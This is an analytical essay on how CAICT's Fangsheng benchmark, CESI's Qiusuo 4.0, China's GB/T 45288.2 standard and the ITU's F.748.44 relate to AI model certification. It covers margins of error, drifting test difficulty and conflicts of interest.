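A benchmark produces a score, such as 86 per cent for a model that solves 172 of 200 arithmetic problems. A standard is a document that sets out how to measure something or what level to reach. It might require testers to use at least 200 problems, run them three times and accept both "9" and "nine" when the answer is nine. Certification is a formal finding that a particular product has reached the level in the standard. If the standard also sets 85 per cent as the minimum for school software, a laboratory can certify that this version of the model meets it.

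A certificate does not show how narrow the pass was. With 200 problems, a model whose true success rate is 83 per cent would still reach 85 per cent about one time in four. If its developer could test it three times with fresh problems and keep the best result, the chance would rise to more than half.

CTTL, a testing laboratory within CAICT, issued a certificate of this kind to Cangjie, a multimodal model from the car-sales platform Autohome. CTTL wrote both the requirements and the test method, which covers general ability, knowledge of cars, multimodal tasks, and security and compliance. It then ran the test and found that Cangjie met the requirements. CTTL's announcement gives no score or pass mark and does not mention Fangsheng.

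### The case for linking them

CAICT's case for connecting benchmarks with standards is spread over several documents. It amounts to three premises:

1. Shared measures make results comparable.
2. Comparable results show which requirements are realistic.
3. Agreed requirements guide developers and buyers.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, says in *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) that its own benchmark standard, F.748.44, aims to provide comparability and help with choosing products. ITBear reported in July 2026 that CAICT also plans to promote its AISHPerf benchmark by writing standards and running tests. The second premise has the least support in these documents and is partly a reconstruction.

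The first premise holds only if testers also share the details, because a "mathematical reasoning" score from school problems is not comparable with one from competition problems.

The second premise rests on a confusion between what models can do and what a job needs. If ten models score between 55 and 70 per cent at diagnosing blast-furnace faults, a minimum of 95 would exclude them all, while a minimum of 65 would admit models that are wrong about a third of the time. Benchmark data shows how many models a requirement would exclude, but a committee also has to know the consequences of a wrong diagnosis to decide how many errors are tolerable.

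Realistic requirements also go out of date. The World Internet Conference's report on AI standards, *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), said an international standard usually takes two to four years. It contrasted this with a finding by the evaluator METR that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would double ten times in three years, and a minimum requirement set at the start would probably exclude almost no systems by the end.

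A requirement can guide companies only if they use it. The 2024 *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* from MIIT, the ministry above CAICT, set targets of more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026 and over 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards. These targets count documents and companies, so meeting them would not show that anyone had built or bought a better model. A requirement also gives developers something to train for, which creates the same risk of narrow tuning as a leaderboard.

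### The national standard GB/T 45288.2

The national standard closest to Fangsheng's subject is GB/T 45288.2-2025, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), which covers metrics and methods for evaluating large models. The Standardization Administration of China (国家标准化管理委员会) issued it on 28 February 2025, and it took effect the same day. The "T" in its number marks it as voluntary.

The standard lists 30 understanding tasks and 16 generation tasks. The understanding tasks include classifying text, mathematical and causal reasoning, explaining code, detecting objects in pictures and answering questions about video. The generation tasks include producing summaries, translations, code, images, video and speech. A model has to pass its basic tasks before testers move on to the advanced ones, which for a text model cover mathematics, long documents, structured data, and understanding and writing code. But the standard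 sets no pass mark, so a laboratory would have to add one before it could certify a model.

The main rules for testers are:

- **Test sets.** Use at least 200 items for each ability, combine open-source items with new ones, and update them regularly.
- **Runs.** Run the test three times and average the results.
- **Judging.** Use programs, trained people or judging models, with people reviewing the judging models' work.
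- **Ratings.** For open-ended answers, have people give one to five points overall and for each of eight qualities, including completeness, truthfulness and harmfulness.

These rules leave a lot of room for results to differ between laboratories, because each laboratory builds its own test set and the rules do not ensure that the sets are equally hard. With 200 items and a success rate of 60 per cent, the margin of error is about 6.8 percentage points. Running the test three times reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers, but not the effect of which items are in the set.

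The drafters also seem to have mixed up two tasks. In the summary table, "text expansion" means adding detail to an existing text, and "text continuation" means writing what comes next from a title or an abstract. The definitions are reversed in the body of the standard, so two laboratories could both follow the document and report different abilities under the same name.

CAICT is not on the list of drafting organisations, and Fangsheng does not appear in the text. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is also under MIIT, is listed first. The list also has several companies whose models such a test would measure, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Zhipu.

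The standard's categories overlap with Fangsheng's mainly in language and multimodal tasks. It has no tests for robots, and its closest test for agents is a task on breaking a job into steps and ordering them. It also leaves out most of what matters in deployment, such as access rules and running costs.

In programming, the standard and Fangsheng-Code 2.0 both cover writing code and finding faults in it, but only Fangsheng-Code 2.0 has unit tests as a separate kind of task. The standard has people rate generated code, although testers can check much of it by running it. The 200-item rule would also be hard for Fangsheng-Code to meet. If each of its four kinds of task counts as one ability, a round would need at least 800 cases, and it has 287 selected ones.

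### Standards that may draw on Fangsheng

No published standard is known to draw on Fangsheng. The most likely candidate is F.748.44, which the ITU approved on 16 March 2025. Like other ITU recommendations, it is voluntary.

CAICT almost certainly had a part in the ITU standard. China Telecom and MIIT proposed the work in April 2024, according to ITU's *Proposed new work item on Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024). CAICT leads the Chinese group that prepares for the ITU committee in charge of the standard. One of the four editors is Yuntao Wang, and the World Internet Conference's report lists a Wang Yuntao (王蕴韬) at CAICT. The ITU doesn't list its editors' employers, so this could be a coincidence, but the name of another editor, Qing Liu, also matches that of a contributor from China Telecom.

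The ITU's overview of benchmarks also has a similar structure, with sections on capabilities, datasets, methods and tools that correspond closely to Fangsheng's four parts. But almost any test needs those four things, and GB/T 45288.2 also has sections on datasets, tools and how to run a test, so the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. The ITU groups abilities into understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. These six groups don't include agents or embodied AI, which are both part of Fangsheng.

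The dates also make it unlikely that Fangsheng's results shaped the proposal. Work on Fangsheng began in 2024, the same year China Telecom and MIIT made their proposal, so few or no scores existed to show which requirements were realistic. If one influenced the other, the influence probably came through shared people and ideas. The standard's summary and contents list do not name Fangsheng, though a mention would fit in the standard's appendix of use cases.

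CAICT has led other standards that overlap less with Fangsheng or have no clear link to it:

- **Embodied AI.** CAICT and more than 40 other organisations drafted China's first industry standard for embodied AI, which includes benchmark methods and was due to take effect on 1 June 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026). Fangsheng covers embodied AI too, but it is unclear whether the drafters used any of its tests.
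- **Model platforms.** In August 2026, 第一财经 (Yicai), in *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布* (2026), reported that MIIT had approved a series of CAICT-led standards for the platforms on which companies process data and train and run models. They concern the platforms, so scores for a model's abilities would be of little use in writing them.

### Qiusuo 4.0 and the aim of a common measure

Qiusuo (求索) 4.0 came out on 13 October 2026, giving China a second official benchmark system with a wide scope. 新京报's *“求索”4.0上线！国内首个人工智能全产业链评测基准发布* (2026), a newspaper report based on state television, called it a benchmark system for national AI standards. The report does not name the operator, but it is probably CESI. Bao Wei, who heads a research office there, explained the system to reporters, and she is also a listed drafter of GB/T 45288.2.

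Qiusuo has 16 test tools and uses realistic workloads from electricity, medicine and steel. Pilot tests have taken place in the finance, electricity and oil industries. Qiusuo alone covers much of what CAICT divides among Fangsheng, AISHPerf and its safety benchmark.

| Name | What it is | Who leads it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45288.2 | National standard | CESI | Understanding and generation in text, images, video and audio |
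| F.748.44 | International standard | ITU, after a Chinese proposal | Six groups of abilities |
| Fangsheng | Benchmark system | CAICT, with the AIIA | Language and multimodal models, agents, embodied AI |
| Qiusuo 4.0 | Benchmark system | Probably CESI | Hardware and software, models and intelligent systems, safety, industry uses |

Qiusuo is meant to provide one test procedure so that results from different settings are comparable, which is much the same as the first premise in CAICT's case for Fangsheng. Having two official systems makes results harder to compare. Suppose a hospital wants a model that gets at least 80 per cent on medical questions, and a model scores 78 on one benchmark and 84 on the other, with 200 questions in each. The margin of error for the six-point difference is about 7.7 points, so the benchmarks may not really disagree. But the model meets the hospital's threshold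 on only one of them, and its developer would naturally advertise the higher score.

A second system can also serve as a check on the first. If CAICT and CESI tested the same versions of 20 models in the same month and ranked them in nearly the same order, buyers would have more reason to trust both systems. If the rankings differed, the institutes could look for the cause in the test items, settings or judging. Neither appears to have published such a comparison, although both belong to the same ministry.

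### Stable standards and changing items

A standard has to stay the same long enough for people to use it, but a benchmark needs new items to limit data contamination. According to the World Internet Conference's report, even a standard that fits the technology when experts write it fits less well as models change.

Drafters can largely avoid the conflict by keeping the method fixed and letting the test items change. GB/T 45288.2, for example, sets a minimum number of items and requires regular updates but contains no items itself.

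GB/T 45288.2 has no rule for adjusting scores when the new items are easier or harder, which matters most once there is a pass mark. If the pass mark is 85 per cent and easier items raise scores by five points, a model that would have scored 81 last year now scores 86 and passes without having improved.

Sometimes the test method has to change. A procedure for marking single answers does not work for an agent that spends an hour repairing software, even if testers keep replacing the questions. The ITU published its general procedure as F.748.77 in December 2025 and has separate standards for particular kinds of model, according to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*. This separation makes methods easier to update, because the ITU can revise the rules for one kind of model without changing the others.

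### One institute with several roles

CAICT helps write standards, runs benchmarks, issues certificates through CTTL and works with companies that develop AI. It also provides the secretariat for MIIT's committee on AI standards. By late 2025 it had promoted 100 international standards at the ITU, of which 53 were published and 47 in progress, according to the World Internet Conference's report. That report also reflects the overlap between CAICT's roles, since CAICT staff made up most of its writing team and one of its two leaders was Wei Kai of CAICT, who presented Fangsheng's results in 2025.

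A company can both help write standards and be assessed by CAICT. According to the same report, the phone maker vivo helped draft standards that include one on phone agents, and it was also the first company to pass CAICT's assessment of phone agents, with the highest rating then available. A company that helps write requirements can argue for ones that suit its product, and it learns them early enough to start designing for them before its rivals, though this is not evidence of favouritism.

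AISHPerf, CAICT's maintenance benchmark, raises a similar concern. It uses records from the company Infinigence, and 科技日报 reported that CAICT plans to keep developing it with Infinigence and Tsinghua University until the whole industry accepts it as a baseline. Any advantage Infinigence has on the test would then become part of the industry's common measure.

There are good reasons for this closeness. Companies have the data and know which faults matter, and an institute that runs tests can see which rules work in practice. Complete separation might make the tests fairer but their tasks less realistic.

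Disclosing which companies supplied test cases would let readers judge the effect on scores. Suppose one company supplied 60 of the 287 cases in a coding test, and its model passed 54 of them and 136 of the other 227. The model would score 66 per cent overall but 60 per cent without the company's cases, and CAICT could publish both figures. ITBear does not name the companies that help build the data for Fangsheng-Code 2.0.

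Outside replication is a stronger check because it does not depend on what CAICT chooses to disclose. A university with no ties to the companies could write its own test items using the published method and see whether the models rank in a similar order. CESI's Bao Wei said that simplified versions of some Qiusuo tools are open source so that companies can quickly reproduce its tests. To reproduce Fangsheng's tests, outsiders would need CAICT's model settings, judging rules and weights.
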